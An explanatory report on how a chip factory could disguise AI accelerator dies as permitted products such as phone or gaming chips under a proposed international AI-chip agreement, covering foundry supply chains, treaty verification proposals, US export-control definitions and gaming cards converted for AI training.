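# Disguising AI accelerator dies as permitted products in a chip factory's declared output

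## How chips are made and what a factory would declare

An AI accelerator is a processor that can train or run large AI models efficiently. Training a leading model takes thousands of these processors, and few factories can make them. Some researchers have therefore proposed international agreements that would track or cap accelerator production. Factories would declare what they make, and inspectors would check the declarations. No such agreement is in force.

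The factories that make AI accelerators also make processors for phones, laptops and game consoles, and an agreement could let them continue making those products. A government or company that wanted more accelerators than the agreement allowed could then try to make them in a declared factory and list them as something else. Whether inspectors would notice depends a good deal on how chips are made and how much each company involved knows about them.

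### From design file to finished package

An advanced chip usually passes through several companies. A design house designs it and sells it but owns no factory; Nvidia is the best-known example in AI. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies have designed. A packaging house mounts the bare silicon in a package, the finished component that connects it to a circuit board, and tests the result. (US export rules call such a company an OSAT, short for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test.)

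The engineers at the design house know what the chip is for. They decide how many arithmetic units it has, how fast it can access its memory and how it connects to other chips, but they rarely design every circuit themselves. By 2025 the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest foundry, had a catalogue of about 93,000 ready-made circuit blocks and libraries. Its partners include 37 suppliers of such blocks and 29 design firms. So a foundry may get its instructions from a firm that did only part of the design work, or did it for someone else.

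The finished design is a design file that describes the geometry of every layer of the chip. Handing this file over for mask making is called tape-out. Before tape-out, software checks that the factory can print the shapes and that the layout matches the circuit diagram. TSMC supplies the technical files for both checks, and neither check concerns the chip's purpose. From tape-out on, the foundry has the chip's complete geometry, but it knows what the chip does mainly from what the customer has told it.

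The next step is to make the photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of them. Lithography machines project each mask onto a wafer, a silicon disc usually 300 mm across, and repeat the pattern side by side until copies cover the disc. Other machines deposit, etch and polish material between exposures, and the sequence takes months. Each finished copy is a die, one rectangular piece of patterned silicon. The people running the line need to know a wafer's lot number, its process recipe and its masks, but not what the product is.

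Probes then test the dies on the wafer, and a saw cuts them apart. The test program normally comes from the design house and can reveal a lot about the chip, because it exercises the chip's parts one after another. Packaging reveals more, because whoever does it sees how many processor dies and how much memory go into each package, which workers on the wafer line may never learn. Most large accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. TSMC's CoWoS packaging service joins several logic dies with stacks of HBM.

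A foundry knows less about what happens to its chips after it ships them. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* warns investors that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips and for what. So knowledge of a chip's purpose lies mostly with the design house and the final buyer, while the foundry knows the shapes and quantities it makes.

### One production line, many products

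TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, using 305 manufacturing technologies. The most advanced of these serve very different markets. Its 3-nanometre generation, for example, is used in both smartphones and what the company calls high-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, PC processors, consumer graphics chips, server processors and networking chips. (Nanometre figures are names for generations of technology; smaller means newer.) TSMC says the newest accelerators and the flagship phone processors of 2025 both relied on its 2- and 3-nanometre generations.

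A factory can use the same lithography machine to make phone chips and AI accelerators. To switch between them, it loads a different set of masks, which produces different dies on the wafer. An inspector who counts machines or measures electricity use can therefore estimate how many wafers the factory processes, but learns very little about the patterns on them.

The process variant used to make a chip hints at the chip's purpose. TSMC tunes some variants, such as N4X and N3X, for the highest clock speeds and aims them at high-performance computing, so a phone chip declared on one of those would look odd. Other variants, such as N3P, serve both phones and data centres. Anyone disguising accelerators would presumably choose one of these shared variants and accept a slightly slower chip.

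The company's public accounts also show why declaring output by broad category would be of little use. TSMC attributes 58% of its 2025 revenue to high-performance computing and 29% to smartphones, but the larger category covers PCs, tablets and game consoles as well as AI servers. A factory could report truthfully at that level while moving any amount of capacity from consoles to accelerators. A useful declaration would have to list each chip design, its customer and the number of wafers. Such a list is called a declared product mix. At a large foundry it would have a great many entries, and customers would regard much of it as a trade secret.

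### What the proposals would require of factories

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains the earliest detailed scheme of the group, modeled on nuclear inspections. It describes how inspectors might verify a national inventory of AI chips. States would report the location, specifications and serial numbers of their chips, and also the machines that make them. Instruments on those machines would record output. Inspectors would look for undeclared equipment and secret rooms, and permanent monitoring at the factory gates would catch undeclared shipments. Baker presents the scheme to show that methods close to accepted nuclear ones could work, but does not recommend it and leaves open which types of chip to include.

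The nuclear record is fairly encouraging for declared sites. Baker found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive international safeguards. The early failures involved secret facilities, which the inspection system was not designed to find. The comparison is weaker for chips because nuclear inspectors can measure the material to establish what it is, while a gate monitor looking for undeclared chip shipments would miss a declared shipment with the wrong product name on it.

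In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) propose factory inspections to establish how many chips a site makes and what kind they are. Floor area and the number of lithography machines would give an upper bound on output. Inspectors could also take sample chips, even midway through production, to confirm that the chips contain whatever built-in controls the parties had agreed on. Wasil and colleagues also suggest that inspectors could learn what kinds of chip a site can produce from its most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. But a site that can make accelerators can usually make phone processors too, so the machines alone would not show which it is making. Their example of how a country might evade factory inspections is hidden manufacturing capacity, and they do not discuss mislabelled output in that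 context.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) list a broader set of measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, including a register of production facilities, documents that track components from one firm to the next, and continuous monitoring of factories through inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. They rate the monitoring as highly feasible within a year, partly because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. They also propose that international experts evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them. They intend this check to detect back doors in the chips' security features, but it is also their most useful measure against mislabelling, because it could show that a chip declared as a phone processor is something else. A small team under strict information security would do the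 work, because the designs are commercially sensitive.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest treaty text. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Under Article VI, a technical body would coordinate monitoring of AI chip production from fabrication onwards, covering HBM, logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. A plant would have to stop making AI chips if tracking them proved infeasible. The governing council, initially the United States and China, could also cap annual production to prevent any party from stockpiling chips, withdrawing and racing ahead.

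Under the article, parties could sell other advanced chips to one another without restriction, but every accelerator would be tracked into a declared data centre and might count against a cap. The only gain from a false label would be avoiding that tracking and the possible cap. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definitions and monitoring methods to future annexes. They acknowledge that a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, unlike the size of a missile in a truck, though they also write in their notes that AI chips are easy to tell apart from others.

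*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists verifying that a plant makes only authorised chip designs as one use of factory inspections. It rates the technological readiness of such inspections as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. This is slightly at odds with the more confident rating in the 2024 catalogue, which shares an author. A plausible explanation is that cameras and interviews need no new invention, while checking thousands of designs in a working factory needs development.

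Even if new accelerators were banned altogether, someone would still have to confirm that the remaining factories make only non-AI chips, as Scher and colleagues note when they discuss a total ban as a fallback. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could easily verify a halt to cutting-edge production. This seems right for idle plants, but if the plants keep running to supply phones and cars, an inspector still has to determine what is on the wafers.

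All of these are proposals on paper. Scher and colleagues write themselves that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### What counts as disguise

A permitted product is a chip type that the agreement lets a factory make without counting it against the cap on accelerators. Disguise here means that a declared factory makes dies that can do the work of an AI accelerator, includes their wafers in its declared total, and lists them as a permitted product. The label may be a lie, or it may be true but misleading, as when a factory correctly declares a graphics chip for games and the buyer trains AI models on it.

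Other methods of getting unauthorised accelerators make the declaration wrong in different ways, so different checks would expose them. The checks below for the first four come mainly from Baker.

| Violation | What the declaration gets wrong | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Secret factory | The site is missing | Satellite images, sales records of equipment suppliers, inspections of suspect sites |
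| Hidden machines in a declared factory | The equipment is incomplete | Searches for hidden rooms, monitoring of purchases and gates |
| Over-production of a declared accelerator | The quantity is too low | Instruments on the machines, records of material purchases |
| Smuggling of finished chips | The recorded location is false | Serial numbers, random checks in data centres, cameras in transit |
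| Disguise | The product type is false or misleading | Examination of the design, the masks or the silicon |

Suppose a factory declares 10,000 wafers a month of phone processors, but 500 of them carry accelerators. Its wafer total is still correct, its purchases of blank wafers match its output, and every shipment has paperwork. A 300 mm wafer holds roughly 60 dies of 800 square millimetres, about the size of the die in Nvidia's H100 accelerator, so those 500 wafers hold about 30,000 dies before losses to defects.

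Disguising 30,000 AI dies, five percent of one plant's monthly output, would be a serious breach. MIRI's draft would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, and Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach that limit. If the disguised dies performed like H100s and ran equally efficiently together, 30,000 of them would reach it in about nine hours. If half of them failed, the rest would still reach it in under a day.

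Disguised chips would be harder to catch after they leave the factory, which is a good reason to check the product before then. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. An owner who split the month's disguised chips among many small sites could keep each site below the size at which detection is likely, though training would be somewhat slower.

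### Deceived and complicit factories

An inspector also has to consider who is lying, because a factory's managers may have been deceived and believe their own declaration. For example, a new design house might order a chip for analysing video from shop cameras. The file passes the usual manufacturing checks, the customer pays on time, and the foundry lists the order as a camera chip. But the die is an accelerator, and the customer is a shell design house that orders chips in its own name for a hidden buyer. Real cases may differ in detail, but AI silicon from TSMC did reach the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei through intermediaries, according to Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips From China* (2025).

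In a case like the camera chip, the inspector can rely on most of what the factory knows at first hand. The design file is the one the factory received, the masks in storage are the ones it used, and the wafer logs and delivery addresses have not been falsified. Its staff will answer questions and may be glad of the help. The unreliable information comes from the customer, especially the chip's stated purpose and the final buyer's identity.

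The managers of a complicit factory know that its declaration is false. For example, a state-owned foundry might agree to make accelerators for its own government and declare them as a phone processor that really exists. The managers can show inspectors the phone processor's design file, masks and dies, then use the accelerator masks when nobody is watching. The factory's records therefore do not prove what it made. Inspectors can rely on what they select and measure themselves, such as a die from a wafer they chose, and on information from people the managers do not control.

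Those people might include a foreign HBM supplier, a separate packaging company or an engineer willing to talk. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well. Wasil and colleagues are less confident because a determined government could keep employees from contacting inspectors. They suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial solution.

Many real cases would fall in between. A sales manager may doubt that the chips are for cameras but decide not to ask. A foundry may be honest while the packaging house that receives its wafers is not. Inspectors would then have genuine but incomplete records, and would need to work out which gaps matter.

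The complicit factory is the harder case for treaty planning and probably the one to design for. Scher and Thiergart assume opponents with a state's resources who are willing to spend billions of dollars to evade verification. Much of the practical experience with mislabelled chips comes from export controls, where a foundry caught up in a case like Huawei's can open its files to investigators. A check that depends on those files could work well there but fail completely against a factory that keeps a second set.

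## What counts as an AI accelerator

An inspector can show that a declaration is false only if the parties have agreed which dies count as accelerators. US export law already has a detailed definition, and chip companies have designed products around it since 2022, which gives some evidence of how such a definition holds up under commercial pressure. Scher and colleagues suggest a simpler approach in the notes to MIRI's draft treaty, where they say that a couple of physical features make AI chips easy to recognise.

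### What makes a die good at AI

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, consists mostly of large tables of numbers called weights. To process a word, a chip multiplies these tables by the incoming data and adds up the results. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, and a large model needs billions of them for every word. An ordinary processor core performs at most a few dozen per clock cycle. Nvidia's H100 has 528 matrix-multiplication units, which the company calls tensor cores, and each performs 512 multiply-accumulates on 16-bit numbers per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, the chip performs about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second, or 989 trillion operations by the usual industry count, which treats the multiplication and the addition as separate operations.

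The length of the numbers matters too. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits per number, while neural networks tolerate a lot of rounding and work well with 16, 8 or sometimes 4 bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less data traffic. The H100 runs twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16.

Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model runs. To produce one word with a simple language model, a chip has to read nearly all of the model's weights from memory. A model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so reading the weights once takes about 21 milliseconds, whereas a laptop chip with 120 GB/s would need more than half a second. One read can serve many users at once, so data centres group requests together.

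Large training runs also depend on fast links between chips, because thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange results. The H100's dedicated links carry 900 GB/s in total. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has no such links and relies on a standard computer slot that carries about 64 GB/s.

Other products share the features of an AI accelerator. Phones have matrix units, graphics cards have fast memory, and network switches have fast links. An accelerator has most of these features in large amounts, so any definition needs to set thresholds for them.

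### The US formulas

US rules list advanced AI chips under an entry called ECCN 3A090 (ECCN stands for Export Control Classification Number). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the entry. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

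TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because each multiply-accumulate is conventionally counted as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, and TPP is totaled over all processing units on the chip. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use short and long numbers on the same scale. For example, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them.

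The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which foundries use in all their advanced processes. Measuring performance relative to this area covers small chips that are not very powerful individually but do a lot of arithmetic for their size, because a buyer could install more of them.

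| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A note to the entry excludes many of these chips. Neither paragraph applies to a chip that has a TPP below 4,800 and is not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more stays on the list whatever its market, although exporters of non-data-centre chips can use licence exceptions.

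The thresholds appear to be current. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, changes which destinations need a licence and what foundries must presume about their customers' chips. The list of changes in a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), includes no new TPP or density figures. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order on terminology.

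The original definition, from October 2022, failed within a year. It covered chips that combined high performance with links of at least 600 GB/s. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but were otherwise much like the controlled chips. The bureau then concluded that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old paragraph with the present paragraphs a and b, which do not depend on link speed.

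### Three worked examples

Nvidia's headline figures include the gain from sparsity, a technique that skips multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised rate. The US formula excludes this gain, so it uses half the advertised rate.

| | H100 | RTX 4090 | RTX 4090D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised 8-bit operations per second (trillions, with sparsity) | 3,958 | 1,321 | 1,177 |
| Without sparsity | 1,979 | 660.5 | 588.5 |
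| TPP (× 8 bits) | 15,832 | 5,284 | 4,708 |
| Die area (mm²) | 814 | 608.5 | 608.5 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 1,008 | 1,008 |

The H100 exceeds every threshold by a wide margin. The RTX 4090's TPP exceeds 4,800, so it is on the list even though Nvidia sells it for games. The RTX 4090D, which Nvidia introduced for the Chinese market at the end of 2023, uses the same die with about a tenth of its units switched off, and its TPP is 2% below the threshold. Its performance density is well above 5.92, so it would fall under a.2 if Nvidia marketed it for data centres, but the note exempts it because Nvidia markets it for games.

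Nvidia also uses this die design in a data-centre card called the L40. The L40's TPP is 2,896, far below the 4090D's, but it is controlled under paragraph b because it is sold for data centres. It therefore needs an export licence, while the faster 4090D does not. That may make sense in export control, where the bureau wants to avoid restricting gamers and has some influence over Nvidia. But a factory inspector who found these dies on a wafer could not tell which of the three cards they would go into.

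### Adding memory and links

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on exporting chips like Nvidia's H200 to China, using memory bandwidth as well as TPP to define which chips the change covered. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials review applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. (DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory and includes both HBM and graphics memory.) The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so it only just qualifies for case-by-case review.

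Applicants must also report the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of DRAM in its package and its peak power use. Interconnect bandwidth means the combined two-way transfer rate over all the chip's inputs and outputs, excluding connections to other chips in the same package. An independent US laboratory must confirm the performance, memory and interconnect figures before shipment, and may test a sample it chooses from the batch.

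These figures cap what a company may export under the easier policy, so a treaty could not copy them as a definition of an accelerator. The rule's way of measuring memory would be useful, though. It counts all the bandwidth between the chip and its DRAM, inside or outside the package, so swapping HBM for equally fast memory of another kind would not lower the measured bandwidth.

A treaty would need a bandwidth floor instead. A floor of 2,000 GB/s, for example, would cover the H100 and H200 and exclude the RTX 4090 and its successor, the RTX 5090, which Nvidia launched in January 2025 with 1,792 GB/s. But a floor would miss a chip that keeps its data in memory on the die itself. Such memory is usually SRAM, which is faster and bulkier than DRAM, and the January rule's bandwidth total does not include it.

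### The argument that AI chips are easy to recognise

Scher and colleagues discuss this problem in a few lines of their treaty notes. Their main concern there is whether monitoring AI chips would burden the makers of other products. Spelled out, with two steps they leave implicit, the argument is:

1. Current AI chips have a large capacity of HBM and specialised matrix-multiplication units, among other identifying features.
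2. Other chips from the same production processes, such as smartphone chips, do not have this combination. (Implicit.)
3. Inspectors can observe the features in what a factory produces. (Implicit.)
4. Inspectors can therefore tell AI chips from the rest easily, and monitoring them would have little effect on other production.

They present this as a snapshot and expect chip designs to change, which is a substantial qualification.

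The processors that train most leading models, including Nvidia's H100 and H200, AMD's MI325X and Google's TPUs, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The definition of HBM is also reasonably clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines it as memory that delivers more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre of its package or stack, whether or not it follows the industry standard. A typical HBM3 stack delivers roughly 7 GB/s per square millimetre and the graphics memory on an RTX 4090 about 0.5, so the threshold separates them by a wide margin.

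But some chips marketed for AI have no HBM. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a data-centre card from 2025, has 96 gigabytes of graphics memory and a TPP of about 8,000. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a data-centre chip with 128 gigabytes of graphics memory. Nvidia meant it for the stage in which a model processes a long input, when arithmetic speed matters more than memory speed.

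Groq, a US company whose technology Nvidia licensed in December 2025, designed its first processor with 230 megabytes of SRAM on the die and no external memory. Storing the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example would take more than 300 of these processors, but the on-die memory runs at about 80,000 GB/s, and Groq built a business on answering queries very quickly. The processor's TPP is 6,000 and its performance density is about 8.3, so it counts as an accelerator under the US formulas, but an inspector who looked only for HBM would miss it. Cerebras, another US company, also relies on SRAM, but it makes each processor out of nearly a whole wafer, so its processors would be hard to mistake for phone chips.

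A chip without HBM can have nearly as much memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic performance as one with it. The H100 has about 0.21 GB/s of bandwidth per unit of TPP, the RTX PRO 6000 server card about 0.20 and the RTX 4090 about 0.19. Some of the graphics-memory cards hold less data per unit of bandwidth, and they lack the H100's fast links, both of which are handicaps in training. A designer who wanted to avoid the HBM marker could build a chip with a similar ratio using graphics memory, but would need more chips to do the same work.

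Matrix units alone don't identify an AI accelerator, because nearly all recent phone and laptop processors have them, usually in a block called a neural processing unit (NPU). Apple's M5, launched in October 2025, also has them in every graphics core. HBM is a better marker, but it has also been used in gaming cards (AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X in 2015), server processors (Intel's Xeon Max), programmable chips and the chips inside large internet routers. Few of these have matrix units on the scale of an accelerator's, so a chip with plenty of both is almost certainly an AI accelerator or something close to it.

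An AI accelerator's distinguishing features are hardest for inspectors to see at the chip factory, where this kind of cheating would happen. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) joins the processor only at packaging, so a wafer leaving the factory has none on it. By examining the layout or the silicon, an inspector could still find the HBM interface, a row of circuits along the edge of the die that connects to the memory stacks. A die with several of these interfaces would be hard to explain as a phone processor.

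Starting in 2023, US officials told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. By January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that smaller chips could also meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that a customer could have a packaging house build a modest-looking chip into a more powerful product.

The conclusion therefore holds for an honest factory making today's designs, which seems to be the case Scher and colleagues have in mind. There, a monitoring body could ignore most phone and car chips. The conclusion is much less reliable if a chip designer knows the markers and works around them. Nvidia produced the A800 only months after link speed became a legal criterion, and it did so openly and within the law.

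### Hard cases

A product's name is a poor guide to its abilities, as the products below show. The TPP figures come from the makers' published rates, excluding any speedup from sparsity.

| Product | Sold for | TPP | Main memory | Meets the 3A090 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | HBM | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Data centres | about 8,000 | Graphics memory | Yes |
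| Groq's first processor | Data centres | 6,000 | On-die SRAM | Yes |
| Nvidia RTX 4090D | Games | 4,708 | Graphics memory | No |
| Nvidia Jetson T5000 | Robots | 4,140 | Laptop-type memory | No |
| Sony PlayStation 5 Pro | Games | 2,400 | Graphics memory | No |
| Nvidia H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | HBM | No |
| NPU of a typical AI laptop | Laptops | 320 | Laptop-type memory | No |
| Bitcoin-mining chip | Mining | 0 | None | No |

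Phone and laptop chips are easy cases. Microsoft requires 40 trillion operations a second from the NPU in its Copilot+ line of AI laptops, which gives a TPP of 320 at 8 bits. About 50 such NPUs would match one H100 on paper, but 2,500 laptops would do far less useful work than 50 H100s because they have slow memory and no fast links. The graphics cores add to the total, but in most laptops the chip's TPP remains well under 1,600.

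Consoles come closer to the threshold. Sony rates the PlayStation 5 Pro, launched in November 2024, at 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second, used mainly for sharpening images with a neural network. That is a TPP of 2,400. Its performance density exceeds 5.92 if the die is smaller than 405 mm², as other console processors of its generation have been. If Sony marketed the same chip for data centres, the chip would probably fall under paragraph a.2, along with much more obvious AI products.

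Robot and car computers are harder still to classify, because they are AI chips. Nvidia's Jetson T5000, which went on sale in August 2025, runs neural networks inside robots and has 128 gigabytes of memory. Its TPP of 4,140 would put it on the control list at any plausible die size if it were for data centres. Its slow memory, at 273 GB/s, limits how well it could run a large model for many users. Elon Musk wrote in August 2025 that Tesla's coming AI5 and AI6 chips, intended for its cars and robots, would be excellent for running models and at least fairly good for training. A factory could truthfully declare such a chip as a car part while chips of the same design went into a data centre.

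Most cryptocurrency mining chips are easy to rule out as AI accelerators, although they look like a natural cover because they are also made in large numbers on advanced production lines and run day and night in warehouses. A Bitcoin chip has a small die and repeats one fixed calculation made of additions, shifts and logical operations, without the multiplications that neural networks need.

The exception is Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a 2021 card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It contains the die of the A100, the H100's predecessor in data centres, with HBM attached, but Nvidia deliberately slowed much of its arithmetic. The market for Ethereum mining cards largely disappeared when Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, but for a time Nvidia legitimately and openly sold an AI accelerator die as a mining product.

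### Capability, design intent and marketed use

A treaty could define an accelerator by what the chip can do, what its designers intended it for, or how its seller markets it. The US entry mixes all three, and the same die can count as an accelerator by one criterion but not by another.

Under a definition by capability, a chip counts if it exceeds a measured threshold, whatever its name. The note in 3A090 on which chips the entry covers lists graphics processors, vision processors, programmable chips and several others, so calling a chip a camera processor does not exempt it. But this definition misses products built to sit just below the threshold. Nvidia's H20, a data-centre chip for China, had a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9, when the thresholds were 2,400 and 3.2. It also had 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, more than the H100, which made it very good at running models.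 In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence even though it was below both thresholds.

Staying below the threshold takes more silicon for the same performance. An openly marketed data-centre chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs more than 750 mm² of die area to keep its density below 3.2. The H20 delivers less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic performance from a die of the same size, so a factory would have to process more than six times as many wafers to supply the same total computing power. This helps a treaty that limits production, at least where training is the concern.

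A capability test also depends on who supplies the numbers. Under 3A090, the peak rate is assumed to be the highest one the maker claims in its product literature. Nvidia has reason to advertise a high figure, but a factory disguising an accelerator would print a low one. Inspectors would have to count the matrix units themselves and estimate the clock speed, as in the H100 calculation above. They would also have to decide whether to count units that the maker has switched off. Counting them seems right for a cap on what factories make, because the factory has produced the full die and someone may later find a way to use those units. The H20, the 4090D and the mining card would then score much higher than the figures on their data sheets.

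The wrongly included products are mostly gaming hardware. At a TPP threshold of 4,800, the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 count as accelerators. At 1,600, with no exemption for consumer products, the PlayStation 5 Pro and Nvidia's mid-range RTX 5070 (TPP 1,976) also count.

Classifying chips by design intent would exclude the console, because its video outputs, graphics circuits and lack of fast links to other processors show that its designers built it for games. An H100 has little graphics hardware and a great deal of memory and link circuitry. A test of intent fails when a company designs one die for several markets, as Nvidia did with the die in the RTX 4090 and the L40. It could also wrongly include the mining card, whose die was designed for data centres, if the card's limits really were permanent. The design house holds most of the evidence of intent outside the silicon, and it can write whatever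 planning documents it likes.

Marketed use is the easiest criterion to check, because an inspector only needs the catalogue, but also the easiest to fake. It wrongly includes weak data-centre cards that could do less AI work than an unrestricted gaming card. More seriously, it lets through powerful chips marketed for other uses. A designer could keep the H100's performance density of 19.4 but make smaller chips with a TPP of 4,799 each. Each chip would need about 247 mm², so 3.3 of them would fit in the area of one H100 die and provide the same total arithmetic. If the seller could pass them off as robot or gaming chips, they would escape 3A090 with almost no loss of arithmetic per unit of silicon area, compared with a sixfold loss for an honestly labelled data-centre chip like the H20. The smaller chips would need extra area for memory connections and be harder to link together, but fewer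 would be lost to manufacturing defects.

Such chips would still be illegal under the US test because their designers would have meant them for data centres, but somebody would have to prove that intent. The Bureau of Industry and Security already reports persistent attempts to get around its rules through intermediaries and shell companies, and warns that customers may misstate a chip's performance to the foundry.

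The US government has also begun to regulate how buyers use chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that listed chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP in total (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or certain other countries. The parties to a treaty probably care most about how chips are used, but a factory cannot declare this in advance, and the rule does not cover chips exempt from 3A090.

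A capability test on the die as manufactured looks like the best starting point for a production cap, with memory bandwidth as an alternative trigger so that chips like the H20 count. Design evidence could help with borderline cases, and marketing should matter little. However, a threshold low enough to stop the 247 mm² chips would also cover a large part of the gaming market. The parties would have to bring those products under the cap or exempt them by name, and if they exempted them, a complicit factory could put an exempted name on a different die.

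## Gaming GPUs and other consumer chips used for training

If the parties exempt gaming products from the cap, a buyer can get around the cap without anyone lying to an inspector. A factory makes dies for gaming cards, declares them accurately and ships them to a company that sells gaming cards. The buyer then orders the cards in bulk and trains AI models on them. Workshops in China have been adapting Nvidia's gaming cards for AI work since at least 2023, and several research groups have measured how well such cards work for training.

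A gaming card is a circuit board that plugs into a PC and carries a graphics processor (GPU), memory chips and a cooler. The chip factory makes only the GPU die. Most of the differences between gaming and professional cards arise after the factory has made the die.

### One die, several products

Nvidia puts its AD102 die in the RTX 4090 gaming card, the RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, and the L40 and L40S data-centre cards. A full AD102 has 144 processor blocks, according to *Nvidia Blackwell RTX deep dive*. The RTX 4090 uses 128 of them and the RTX 6000 Ada uses 142.

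The next generation's largest graphics die, the 750 mm² GB202, follows the same pattern. It has 192 blocks. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* counts 170 working blocks in the RTX 5090 gaming card and 188 in the RTX PRO 6000, which Nvidia sells for workstations and servers. Nvidia's paper on the workstation range describes the GB202 cards as "configured to serve different usage models and market segments".

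Chip companies switch blocks off partly because a die this large often has a defect somewhere, and the die still works without the damaged block. They decide which product a die goes into after testing it, so even an honest foundry that has just finished a wafer of GB202 dies can't say how many will end up in gaming cards.

In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) compared the two GB202 cards before choosing the RTX 5090 to train a language model. The table combines their figures with Nvidia's.

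| | RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working blocks (of 192) | 170 | 188 | Nvidia switches blocks off on the finished die |
| Cache on the die | 96 MB | 128 MB | Nvidia switches part of it off |
| 16-bit training rate (trillion operations per second) | 209.5 | 503.8 | Mostly a limit that Nvidia sets for gaming cards |
| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | Memory chips on the circuit board |
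| Fast chip-to-chip links | None | None | No difference: the die has none |
| Public rental price | Hardly any on offer | $1.89 an hour | Nvidia's licence terms |

The training rates differ by a factor of 2.4. During training, a chip usually multiplies low-precision numbers but adds up the results at 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up. Nvidia's gaming cards run half as fast with 32-bit sums as with 16-bit sums. Luo and colleagues call this limit artificial because the same circuits run at full speed in the professional card.

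Neither AD102 nor GB202 has Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip links or an interface for HBM, and no workshop can add those to a finished die. This separates both the RTX 4090 and the L40S, which contain the same AD102 die, from chips like the H100. Nvidia also uses software to limit how the cards send data through the PCIe slot. An L40S can send data directly to another L40S, while RTX 4090s have to pass it through the server's main memory.

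The two products have identical wafers, masks and design files, so the most precise truthful declaration would be "GB202", with a note that some of the dies will go into data centres.

### The conversion workshops

Gaming cards fit badly into servers. Some versions of the RTX 4090 take up as much room as four slots, and their large fans need space around them. In November 2023 a visitor to a Chinese plant posted photographs on a Baidu forum of the cards being rebuilt to take up less room. Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090* reports that workers removed the AD102 dies and memory chips and mounted them on more compact boards with blower coolers, which push hot air out of the back. The new cards needed only two slots. Thubron's *Chinese companies are turning banned RTX 4090 cards into AI products* reports that the plant tested the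 new cards on AI software before selling them, and also sold the leftover coolers and bare boards.

The photographs showed pallets of cards from several well-known brands. The plant had reportedly received them before US restrictions on the RTX 4090 took effect, so the sellers may well not have broken any export rules.

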